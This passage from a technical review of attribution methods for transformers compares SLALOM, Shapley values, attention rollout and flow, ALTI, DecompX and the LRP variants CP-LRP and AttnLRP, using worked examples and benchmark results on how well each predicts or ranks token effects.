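If a model really is a SLALOM, a small number of queries recovers all its parameters. Running each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary alone gives the values. Running token a together with a token b of a different value then gives a's share of the attention,

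α = (F(a, b) − v(b)) / (v(a) − v(b))

and s(a) − s(b) = log(α / (1 − α)). One pair for each token except the reference token is enough, so the total is 2|V| − 1 queries. For "worst perfect", the share of "perfect" is 2.6/5.1 = 0.51, so the two words are almost equally important. In practice, the minimal set of queries is numerically unstable, and Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to many more outputs. One version, SLALOM-eff, learns from random pairs of tokens. Another, SLALOM-fidel, learns from copies of the text with up to five tokens removed.

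SLALOM includes only those interactions between tokens that come from averaging. No choice of importances fits the earlier "not bad" example, because a weighted average of two negative values can't be positive. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases. It would also be a poor choice for a model that did add up separate token contributions.

The formula does explain why a positive word can lower a positive score. Removing token i from a SLALOM lowers the output by

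αᵢ (vᵢ − F) / (1 − αᵢ)

which is negative if the token's value is below the current output. Take two equally important words with values of 4 and 1. Together they score 2.5. Removing the weaker word raises the score to 4, although that word is positive on its own. Both "this word is positive" and "this word lowers the score" are true, and a single number can express only one of them.

### Ranking tokens and predicting outputs

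To test SLALOM, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from each text and used the explanations to predict how the output of small sentiment classifiers would change. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the closest competitor, relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the layers. The other methods with one score per token did about as well as relevance propagation, and the researchers suggest that these methods may have reached the limit of what a linear surrogate can do.

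The comparison slightly favors SLALOM-fidel, which has two parameters per token and was fitted to the same kind of change that the test measures. Shapley values instead average over sets of tokens of every size, including those in which nearly all the text is missing. The comparison is still good evidence that the form of the surrogate matters, because the linear methods included LIME, which also fits its scores to the model's outputs for altered copies of the text.

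The advantage disappears in tests that use only the order of the scores. The insertion test starts without the tokens, adds them from the highest score to the lowest and measures how quickly the model reaches its prediction. Lower results are better. For film reviews, SLALOM-fidel and SHAP, a widely used method for approximating Shapley values, both averaged 0.032 over the three models. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens first, and higher results are better. For film reviews, SLALOM-fidel got 0.866 and SHAP got 0.868. For restaurant reviews, SHAP beat the better version of SLALOM in the deletion test, 0.854 to 0.801.

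These results are compatible because ranking tokens and predicting outputs are different tasks. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the predictions wrong. The best additive scores for "not bad" rank the two words correctly, though they give the wrong size for the effect of every removal. The ranking tests require a single number per token, so the paper uses v·exp(s) for SLALOM. That expression leaves out the comparison with F in the removal formula and can give the wrong sign for a token's effect, as it does for the weaker word above. It still ranked the tokens about as well as SHAP did.

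Additive scores may work well for choosing which words to look at first, even when predictions based on them are badly wrong about what happens if those words are removed.

### One score, opposite behaviours

Leemann and colleagues' theorem depends on the details of attention. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can infer from the scores alone, without using the model's architecture. They consider methods that are both complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

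The user sees a feature's score and has to decide between two accounts of how the output changes near the current input, such as whether it rises or falls as the feature increases. Theorem 3.3 limits how well the user can do in the worst case over all models that fit each account. The chance of accepting the first account when it is true, plus the chance of accepting the second when it is true, is at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

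An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the current input 1. The function f(x) = x rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another function equals 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that, so it also goes from 0 to 1 but is falling at x = 1. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases, so the score doesn't help determine whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. With more features, the proof can use models that ignore all the others, and linearity guarantees that the score stays the same.

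The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions like the ones above. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. But the theorem is about what a user can conclude without knowing anything else about the model, and training might produce only well-behaved functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the experiments used text or transformers.

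The proof also assumes that features can take more than a few values, whereas a token in a removal test is either present or absent. A similar problem still arises in removal tests, because the leave-one-out score counts a token's interactions in full and the Shapley value counts them only in part. A Shapley value alone therefore doesn't determine what removing the token would do.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a related distinction between faithful and informative explanations. An informative explanation has to narrow down how the model behaves beyond what is already known from the prediction. The gradient of a step function is correctly computed from the model, but it is uninformative because it is zero wherever it exists, however high the steps are.

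Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. This always works in principle but can take many runs. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%. Tokens are easier in one respect, since measuring the effect of removing a token takes only one extra run.

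### How large the errors have to be

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) tries to measure how much error even the best additive scores must have. One test case is the product of d features that are each 0 or 1. When all of them are 1, the output is 1, and removing any feature or group of features lowers it to 0. The actual drop is therefore always 1, while the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' scores. The paper adds up the errors over all 2ᵈ sets of features and uses linear programming to find a lower bound on the total for any choice of scores.

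For d features, with d from 2 to 20, the bound grows roughly like e^(0.665d). This growth is conjectured, but not proved, to continue for larger d. The number of sets grows faster, like e^(0.693d), so the average error per set slowly falls. For 20 features, the fitted curve gives an average of about 0.18.

That average, which can be achieved by giving each of the 20 features a score of 0.1, is misleading in the other direction. Most sets contain about ten features, so the scores correctly predict a drop close to 1. But the scores do worst on the small removals that people are most likely to try. For example, they predict a drop of 0.1 when a single feature is removed, and the actual drop is 1.

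Insertion gives a very different result for the same product, because the output stays at 0 until the last feature is added. Scoring every feature zero is then correct for every set except the full one, so the total error is only 1 even though these scores imply that no feature matters. You et al. therefore use a sum of two overlapping products for their insertion bound. This bound also grows with d, but much more slowly than the number of sets, so the average error for 20 features is about 0.0002. Anyone who reports a low average error should say which sets they averaged over.

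A single score for the whole group of features would describe the product exactly, and You and colleagues prove that one score per term is enough for any polynomial. The product is an extreme case because it consists entirely of one interaction. The invented induction head in the previous section had a similar three-way term. However, the bounds don't show how often trained transformers contain such terms or how large they are.

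### Dividing credit without an additive model

None of these results contradicts the definition of the Shapley value, which applies to any value function, additive or not. Leemann and colleagues' appendix, for example, gives a formula for the Shapley values of SLALOM, which isn't additive. The scores sum to the total even then, because the Shapley rule works by dividing up that total. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

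This reply answers one of Leemann and colleagues' objections quite well. They applied SHAP to rows of "perfect" and found that the scores were higher than the true weight of 1.5 for short rows and lower for long ones. The scores did not recover the additive rule behind the data because the transformers had not learned it, but the scores did correctly divide the models' output. If a model's output stays the same distance c above the baseline for any number of copies n, the only fair division gives each copy c/n.

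The reply is less helpful to people who read the scores as predictions, as many do. Leemann and colleagues take a score of φᵢ to mean that removing token i should lower the output by φᵢ, a reading they also find in work on relevance propagation. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The definition doesn't support that conclusion, because a rule could also have a Shapley value of zero if it helps in some combinations and harms in others, as "bad" does in "not bad". Dropping the rule and recalculating the result would show whether it has an effect.

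## What is lost when attention maps are combined across layers?

A transformer already computes attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 at each position, so a map of them looks like a division of credit. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that this is misleading. In their experiments, the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores, and very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the experiments treated the weights as free to vary independently of the parameters that compute them. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), their position is that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

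Different weights can also give the same prediction when a word appears twice in the input. The word may matter a great deal even if it makes no difference which copy a head attends to.

Stacking layers adds another problem because, above the first layer, the weights refer to positions that each hold a mixture of tokens. Several methods try to undo this mixing by tracking, from the input upwards, how much each token has contributed to every position.

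### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two such methods. Both average a layer's attention weights over its heads, which gives a matrix A with one row for each position. Because attention adds to what a position already holds, both methods then mix in the identity matrix I in equal parts:

Â = ½A + ½I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices, from the top layer L down to the first:

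R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

The entry of R in row i and column j is token j's score at position i. It adds up the products of the weights along every path from token j to position i.

The invented model for the input A, B, A can serve as an example. Let the head in layer 1 always attend to the previous token, or to itself at position 1. In layer 2, position 3 gives 0.965 of its attention to position 2 and splits the rest equally between the other two. Halving these weights and adding ½ for position 3 itself gives 0.009, 0.482 and 0.509. In layer 1, the same step leaves position 1 unchanged, while positions 2 and 3 each become half themselves and half the token before. The scores at position 3 are then

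first A: 0.009 · 1 + 0.482 · 0.5 = 0.25

B: 0.482 · 0.5 + 0.509 · 0.5 = 0.50

last A: 0.509 · 0.5 = 0.25

All three tokens matter, so this looks sensible. But masking the first A makes the attention in layer 2 uniform and still leaves position 1 with a score of exactly 0.25, because heads read from position 1 whatever it holds.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the final position without exceeding any capacity, so a path can carry no more than its smallest weight. In the example, the scores are 0.49, 0.98 and 0.50. They sum to 1.97, although only 1 unit can leave position 3, because each score is calculated separately and the calculations reuse the same capacity.

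Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" symbol and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but attention in the first layer alone reached 0.69. For a sentiment classifier, they compared the attention scores with gradients instead, and none of the methods had a correlation above 0.14.

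They also warned that both methods favour early tokens in models with a causal mask, because more positions can attend to them. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) corrected for position and still found that the first token received the most flow in GPT-2, whatever the input.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) claim that attention flows are Shapley values when the players are all tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. Attention flow would then have the guarantees of the Shapley value without requiring exponential computation. In their proof, they assume that blocking one token leaves the flow through the other tokens in its layer unchanged, so each token adds the same amount to any set it joins.

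Metzger and colleagues point out that flow scores can differ from Shapley values when tokens compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 into a node that can pass on only 0.5. The first token added delivers 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each token a Shapley value of 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm run on the whole network may instead return 0.5 and 0, or any other split. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found that such ties are frequent in practice and concluded that the scores in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof are not well defined. They added a penalty term that selects a unique flow.

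The claim does hold for a very simple game. Compute a flow fᵢ for each token, and define the value of a set as the sum of its members' flows:

v(S) = Σ fᵢ, summing over the tokens i in S

The payoff in this game is a sum, with no interactions between tokens, so each token's Shapley value is its own flow. Metzger and colleagues use such a game and call the result trivial. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also define the payoff as a sum in the theorem about their unique flow. But any list of numbers becomes a list of Shapley values if the payoff is defined as their sum. This includes rollout scores, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say cannot be Shapley values.

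The game also divides the total flow rather than the model's output. If the flow starts from a single position, the total is always 1 for confident and uncertain predictions alike, because the weights at every position sum to 1.

An example from Metzger and colleagues shows how far attention flow can differ from a token's influence on the prediction. A sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer." a probability of 0.89 of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji lowered this to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely label. Attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and assigned the emoji little importance.

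### Measuring what attention moves

A large attention weight matters little if the vector it multiplies is close to zero. For this reason, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector. For a layer with several heads, the contribution of position j to position i is

‖ Σₕ aʰᵢⱼ Mʰ xⱼ ‖

where h runs over the heads. A resting position with zero value gets no credit by this measure, however much attention it receives.

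Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, then included the vector already at position i and the layer normalisation that follows attention in BERT. If the standard deviation is held fixed, the normalisation applies to each contribution separately. They found that attention mixes tokens less than researchers had assumed, because much of each position's vector comes from the position itself. Rollout does not reflect this because it fixes the weight of the position's own vector at one half.

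These measures describe one layer at a time. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) added the second normalisation, which follows the feed-forward layer, and used rollout to multiply the resulting matrices across layers. It leaves out the feed-forward layer's output because that layer is not linear. The paper evaluates each version by its rank correlation with gradient times input. For a BERT sentiment classifier, the correlation was −0.24 for ordinary rollout and 0.73 for vector lengths with the actual residual stream. Adding the first normalisation lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second as well raised it to 0.77.

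Such large swings suggest that vector length is a fragile measure. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, give two reasons. Length ignores direction, and a few dimensions with very large values can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, asks how close each contribution is to the layer's result. If Tᵢⱼ is the contribution of position j and yᵢ is the result at position i, then j's share is proportional to

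max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢⱼ‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI scales the shares at each position to sum to 1 and multiplies the layers' matrices as in rollout.

Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −1 along a single dimension, so the result is 2. Measuring contributions by vector length gives the tokens shares of 75% and 25%. ALTI gives the first token 100%, because the second token's contribution is further from the result than zero is. Neither method shows that the second token lowered the result.

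ALTI did well in tests that remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure the average drop in the predicted class's probability. For BERT on short film reviews, the drop was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for the best gradient method, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for rollout. GlobEnc did worse than all five gradient methods on this test, even though its scores correlate highly with gradient scores. Ferrando and colleagues also found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference. It may matter in GlobEnc mainly because it offsets the way the first normalisation distorts vector lengths.

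### From shares to logits

ALTI measures how much each token contributes to the last layer's vector, but it doesn't include the step that turns that vector into a prediction. A token that supports the predicted label can therefore get the same score as one that opposes it.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, which starts with the logit. With attention frozen, each position's contribution to the final position in each layer adds a positive or negative amount to the logit. ALTI-Logit divides this amount among the input tokens according to their ALTI shares in that position. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6. ALTI-Logit keeps the feed-forward layers'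 direct contribution to the logit as a separate term and does not assign it to any token.

The shares are still a crude summary. A position may contain equal amounts of two tokens, while the next head copies only the part that came from one of them. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this loss by carrying whole vectors upwards. They write the state at position i as a sum with one vector for each input token k:

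xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ₍ₖ₎

A head then turns token k's vectors into Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ₍ₖ₎, and every later step also transforms each token's vectors separately. For the feed-forward layer's activation function f, DecompX multiplies each part of a neuron's input z by f(z)/z, so that the parts sum to f(z). It also divides the model's bias terms among the tokens. Finally, it passes the vectors through the classifier, and the resulting scores for each label sum to that label's logit.

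DecompX's token scores add up exactly to the output, but the way it divides the output among tokens is a convention. For example, the earlier neuron that acts as a logical "and" outputs 0.5 if two tokens are both present. DecompX splits the neuron's offset equally, so each token gets 0.25, although removing either one lowers the output by the full 0.5. These scores are the Shapley values in this case, so they also don't show the interaction between the tokens.

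Modarressi and colleagues, who developed DecompX, found that it did much better than earlier methods. When they masked the words it scored highest in short film reviews, the predicted label's probability fell by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.340 for integrated gradients. Leaving out the classifier weakened the results more than leaving out the feed-forward layers.

### Credit for redirecting attention

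All of these methods treat the attention weights from the original run as constants. They differ in what else they include and in how much information they pass from one layer to the next.

| Method | Parts of the model it includes | What it holds fixed | What it takes from the layers below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Attention weights, a fixed half for the residual stream | Attention weights | Products of weights |
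| Flow | Same as rollout | Attention weights | Capacities of paths |
| Norm-based analysis (2021 version) | Attention weights and values, residual stream, first normalisation | Attention weights, standard deviation | Nothing; it covers one layer |
| GlobEnc | Same, plus the second normalisation | Attention weights, standard deviations | One number per pair of positions |
| ALTI | Attention weights and values, residual stream, first normalisation | Attention weights, standard deviation | One share per pair of positions |
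| ALTI-Logit | Attention weights and values, residual stream, normalisation before attention, step from vectors to logits | Attention weights, standard deviations | ALTI shares |
| DecompX | All of these, plus feed-forward layers, biases and the classifier | Attention weights, standard deviations, activation ratios | One vector per input token |

A token can therefore get credit for information that heads copy from it, but not for changing where they attend. In the A, B, A example, DecompX gives all the credit to B and none to either A, as frozen attention did earlier. ALTI-Logit gives the first A some credit, in proportion to the size of its tag at position 2, and the last A none. Rollout gave 0.25 to each A, but only because it does not account for whether the last head copied anything from them. Carrying whole vectors corrects that error, but also removes the credit that rollout gave each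 A.

One of the datasets Ferrando and colleagues used to test ALTI-Logit has natural sentences of this kind. In "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the next word should be "Evelyn". Replacing the second "Lee" with "Evelyn" would make "Lee" the right answer, so that name determines which of the first two to copy. But the benchmark counts only the earlier "Evelyn" as correct evidence, so a method that gives no credit to the second "Lee" can get a perfect score.

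Sentiment tests are also unlikely to expose the problem. A word like "depressing" carries the information the classifier needs, so a method that tracks only copied content can find it. The high scores of ALTI and DecompX are good evidence that they rank such words well, but weak evidence that they would find words that affect the output mainly by redirecting attention.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

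Plain rollout has performed poorly in recent text benchmarks. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared fourteen methods on five classification datasets, masking between 10% and 90% of the highest-scoring tokens. Rollout came last on four of the datasets. Attention flow came last on the fifth and usually ranked in the middle or lower half on the others. Their own variant of flow did best on four datasets. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and keeps only positive products. Its lead over integrated gradients was sometimes small (0.439 to 0.434 for Amazon reviews).

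Unlike rollout and ordinary flow, the gradient takes the model's output into account. It measures how much the output would change if an attention weight changed, but it doesn't identify which tokens determined that weight. The second "Lee" would therefore still receive no attribution for its effect on the attention weights.

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reasons about images and text. When they ranked only parts of the image and restored the highest-ranked first, rollout came second on two of six benchmarks. When they ranked image and text tokens together and removed the highest-ranked first, it came seventh or last on five of the six, behind information flow routes, a method that traces paths through a model's components.

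The researchers' own method, VTRACE, scored best on every benchmark. It first measures how well the information that attention moves from one token to another agrees with the receiving token's total update. Like rollout, it then adds up paths through the text, both direct and indirect, including those through the model's written reasoning. Without the indirect paths, its average score for restoring image and text tokens fell from 0.610 to 0.470. Combining many steps can therefore still be useful when the measure for each step is better than a raw attention weight, though VTRACE also takes the weights as given.

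Neither comparison included ALTI, GlobEnc or DecompX, whose results above come from BERT and similar classifiers. In 2025, however, Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with relevance propagation on subject-verb agreement.

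## How should credit be split when queries, keys and values multiply?

Methods that freeze attention, such as ALTI-Logit and DecompX, give the values all the credit whenever a head multiplies them by attention weights. Relevance propagation allows a choice of how to split the credit. It passes the output score backward through the network, dividing it at each step among that step's inputs by a fixed rule. A token's score is the total that reaches its embedding.

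### Conserving the score

Most versions aim for conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer has the same total:

Σ R(layer 0) = Σ R(layer 1) = … = output

For a linear step zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ, the usual rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron, so z = 2, and the neuron has a relevance of 2. The inputs then receive relevances of 3 and −1. If the neuron has a bias, some of the relevance goes to the bias, so the token scores sum to the output minus the relevance assigned to biases. An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes to that input.

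Different rules can satisfy conservation and still give different scores. The αβ-rules, common in image models, divide relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. They multiply the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. For the same neuron, α = 2 and β = 1 give scores of 4 and −2, while α = 1 and β = 0 give 2 and 0. Both pairs sum to 2, as do the linear rule's 3 and −1.

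### Why gradient times input fails in attention

Gradient times input is also a propagation rule, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, point out. By the chain rule, it passes relevance from the outputs yⱼ of a step to its inputs xᵢ as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ/yⱼ) Rⱼ

For a linear step, this is the rule above. For other steps, one can predict the change in total relevance from how much the output grows when all the inputs grow by 1%. A linear output grows by 1%, and the total stays the same. The product of two inputs grows by about 2%, and the total doubles. Layer normalisation cancels the growth almost entirely, so the relevances of its inputs sum to almost zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction left is 1 − Var/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε at one millionth,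 about a millionth of the total remains.

Attention has products and a softmax, so the error takes a different form. Let sⱼ be the attention score of position j, aⱼ its weight, and uⱼ what its value would add to the output with a weight of 1. For a single head whose output is Σ aⱼuⱼ, the relevances of the inputs exceed the output by

2 · [Σ aⱼsⱼuⱼ − (Σ aⱼsⱼ)(Σ aⱼuⱼ)]

The bracket is the covariance of attention scores and values under the attention weights. It appears once for the queries and once for the keys. Ali and colleagues state the result for inputs that average zero, but their derivation gives the same term without that condition. In the earlier A, B, A example, the bracket is 1.36, and counting it twice raises the sum of the attribution scores from 9.65 to 12.37.

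Their remedy is to freeze the attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalisation. All the relevance of a head's output then goes to the values:

R(xⱼ) = Σᵢ (aᵢⱼxⱼ / Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ) R(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the head's output at position i, and the formula applies to each vector entry separately. Queries and keys get no credit. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". It takes only a few lines of code, because one can block gradients through the frozen quantities and then run gradient times input as usual.

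CP-LRP did better than gradient times input on all nine datasets that Ali and colleagues used, but freezing attention contributed little to the improvement on some tests. In an insertion test on short film reviews, which measured the probability of the correct class, gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing attention alone raised this to 0.855, freezing the standard deviations alone raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. For long film reviews, freezing attention alone lowered the score slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911. Freezing attention helped more in a test that removes the least relevant tokens first, where adding it to the normalisation rule reduced the error for short reviews from 1.78 to 1.56.

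### Halving each product

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP can't explain where a head looks, since no relevance ever reaches the queries or keys. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of every product equally between its two factors. If one entry of a head's output is o = Σ aⱼvⱼ, the linear rule first gives each term its share of R(o), and the weight and the value then get half each:

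R(aⱼ) = R(vⱼ) = ½ · (aⱼvⱼ / o) · R(o)

The weight collects such halves from every entry of the value vector. An equal split is the Shapley value of a product when "absent" means zero, because removing either factor has the same effect. The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax to the attention scores:

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ · [R(aⱼ) − aⱼ Σₖ R(aₖ)]

Finally, each attention score is itself a sum of products of query and key entries, so the method halves its relevance once more.

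Papers disagree about whether the softmax rule conserves relevance. Arras and colleagues say that it doesn't, while You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, say that AttnLRP's rules conserve it locally. Adding up the formula over all positions gives

Σ R(sⱼ) = Σ sⱼR(aⱼ) − (Σ aⱼsⱼ)(Σ R(aₖ))

The rule can lose relevance. If every attention score is zero, the result is zero, however much relevance the weights had. The rule can also create relevance. Suppose two positions have scores of 2 and 0, and their weights have relevances of 5 and −5. The relevance going in totals 0, but the scores get 10 and 0, which total 10. So Arras and colleagues are right about the scores that reach the tokens.

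Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the gap and assign it to a hidden bias, because a softmax over N zeros outputs 1/N, much as a neuron with a bias has an output when its inputs are zero. No relevance is lost if this bias counts as a recipient. They also tried two rules that assign all the relevance to the attention scores. Under these rules, relevances in Llama 2-7b grew to around 10¹⁵, whereas with AttnLRP they stayed between −4 and 4. The values grow so large because such rules can give relevance to an attention score of zero, and the next step divides by that score.

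In the A, B, A example, half of the 9.65 goes to B's value and half to its attention weight. The softmax rule passes on only 0.68 of the weight's 4.82, split equally between the query and key, and the hidden bias absorbs the rest. If the copying in layer 1 counts as a fixed linear step, the query's 0.34 goes to the last A and the key's 0.34 to the first A.

| Method | B | Each A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
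| Gradient times input | 9.65 | 1.36 | 12.37 |
| CP-LRP | 9.65 | 0 | 9.65 |
| AttnLRP | 4.82 | 0.34 | 5.51 |
| Shapley | 5.44 | 2.10 | 9.65 |
| Leave-one-out | 9.65 | 6.31 | 22.27 |

AttnLRP gives the As some credit for redirecting attention, but only 7% as much as it gives B. The softmax rule relies on the gradient, which is small here because the softmax is nearly saturated. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this problem and note that relevance can still flow through the values. That keeps the method stable, but it doesn't restore the credit the As lose.

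Because each head halves the relevance passed back through it, a token whose content travels through three heads in a row receives only an eighth of the relevance along that route. The rest goes to the attention weights along the way, where the softmax may absorb it.

### The order of multiplication

AttnLRP splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors, so the scores depend on how the software groups the multiplications. You et al. give the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4, the 4 gets 12 and the other two factors get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Both networks compute the same function, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that identical functions get identical explanations. Sundararajan et al. proposed this axiom alongside integrated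 gradients. Dividing the triple product in one step would give each factor 8.

Leave-one-out gives each factor a score of 24, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. No conserving rule can reproduce these scores. For a product of n factors with output y, leave-one-out scores sum to n·y and conserving scores sum to y, so they can agree only if n = 1 or y = 0. Gradient times input also gives each factor 24, which is possible because it doesn't conserve relevance here.

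The credits 8, 8, 8 and 24, 24, 24 have the same proportions, but the proportions can also differ between methods when the output combines products and single terms. Let the output be ab + d, with ab = 6 and d = 4. Leave-one-out gives 6 to a, 6 to b and 4 to d. Halving the product's credit gives 3, 3 and 4, so d moves from last place to first. CP-LRP, with a as the attention weight, gives 0, 6 and 4. Under the linear rule for the sum, a and b share 6, so no division can rank both above d.

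To see whether grouping matters in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from a small attention model. Without it, one can multiply the queries by the keys first, or the keys by the values first, and get the same output. Under the halving rule, the values get half the relevance and the queries a quarter in the first case, and the reverse in the second. The researchers built both versions with the same weights and applied them to images of handwritten digits. The AttnLRP scores of the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

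Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions because they depend only on the function. Their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't make scores good predictors of the effects of removal. The experiment is less informative about ordinary transformers, because the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping. The halving rule then has one natural order to follow, but the credit still depends on that order, and nothing in the function itself favours it.

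### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. then calculated the correlation between both methods' scores and leave-one-out scores in BERT sentiment classifiers. For short film reviews (the SST dataset), the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. For the longer reviews in the IMDB dataset, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. The correlations for attention rollout and integrated gradients were between −0.05 and 0.08.

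They also applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention to some layers and AttnLRP's to the rest. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when they stopped sending relevance through the softmax in middle and late layers. They conclude from this that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But the comparison can't fully separate the softmax rule's effect from the halving rule's, because CP-LRP drops both.

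As with SLALOM, better predictions did not always mean a better ranking. On SST, removing the highest-scoring tokens first lowered the model's output further with AttnLRP than with CP-LRP (0.05 against 0.22). When the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first, the output stayed higher with CP-LRP (1.00 against 0.88). AttnLRP did slightly better on the difference between the two deletion orders (0.83 against 0.79). On IMDB, CP-LRP did better in both orders, with a difference of 6.75 against AttnLRP's 6.36.

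Most surprisingly, leave-one-out's difference was 0.78 on SST and only 3.14 on IMDB, less than half that of either propagation method. The deletion test keeps removing tokens, so a word that is redundant at first may matter once similar words are gone. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore a weaker objection to a method if someone only wants to rank tokens.

### Finding the subject of a verb

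Arras and colleagues used a task where grammar suggests which word should matter. They took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb. For each correct prediction, they explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms and checked how high the subject ranked. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the subject comes first, ½ if second, and so on. They did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT.

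| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.149 |
| BERT large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.326 |

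Both methods that freeze attention perform better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 but worse on Llama. The gaps are large, and their direction is the same in the small and large versions of each model. Arras and colleagues say they don't yet understand why.

Two differences between the models may help explain the results. Llama's feed-forward layers multiply two vectors together, so AttnLRP's halving rule applies there as well as in attention. GPT-2 has no such product, but neither does BERT, where AttnLRP still did better than CP-LRP. The other difference is the special token at the start of Llama's input. In the sample heat maps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave this token a lot of credit, which would lower the subject's rank. That might explain some of ALTI-Logit's losses on Llama, but not AttnLRP's on GPT-2.

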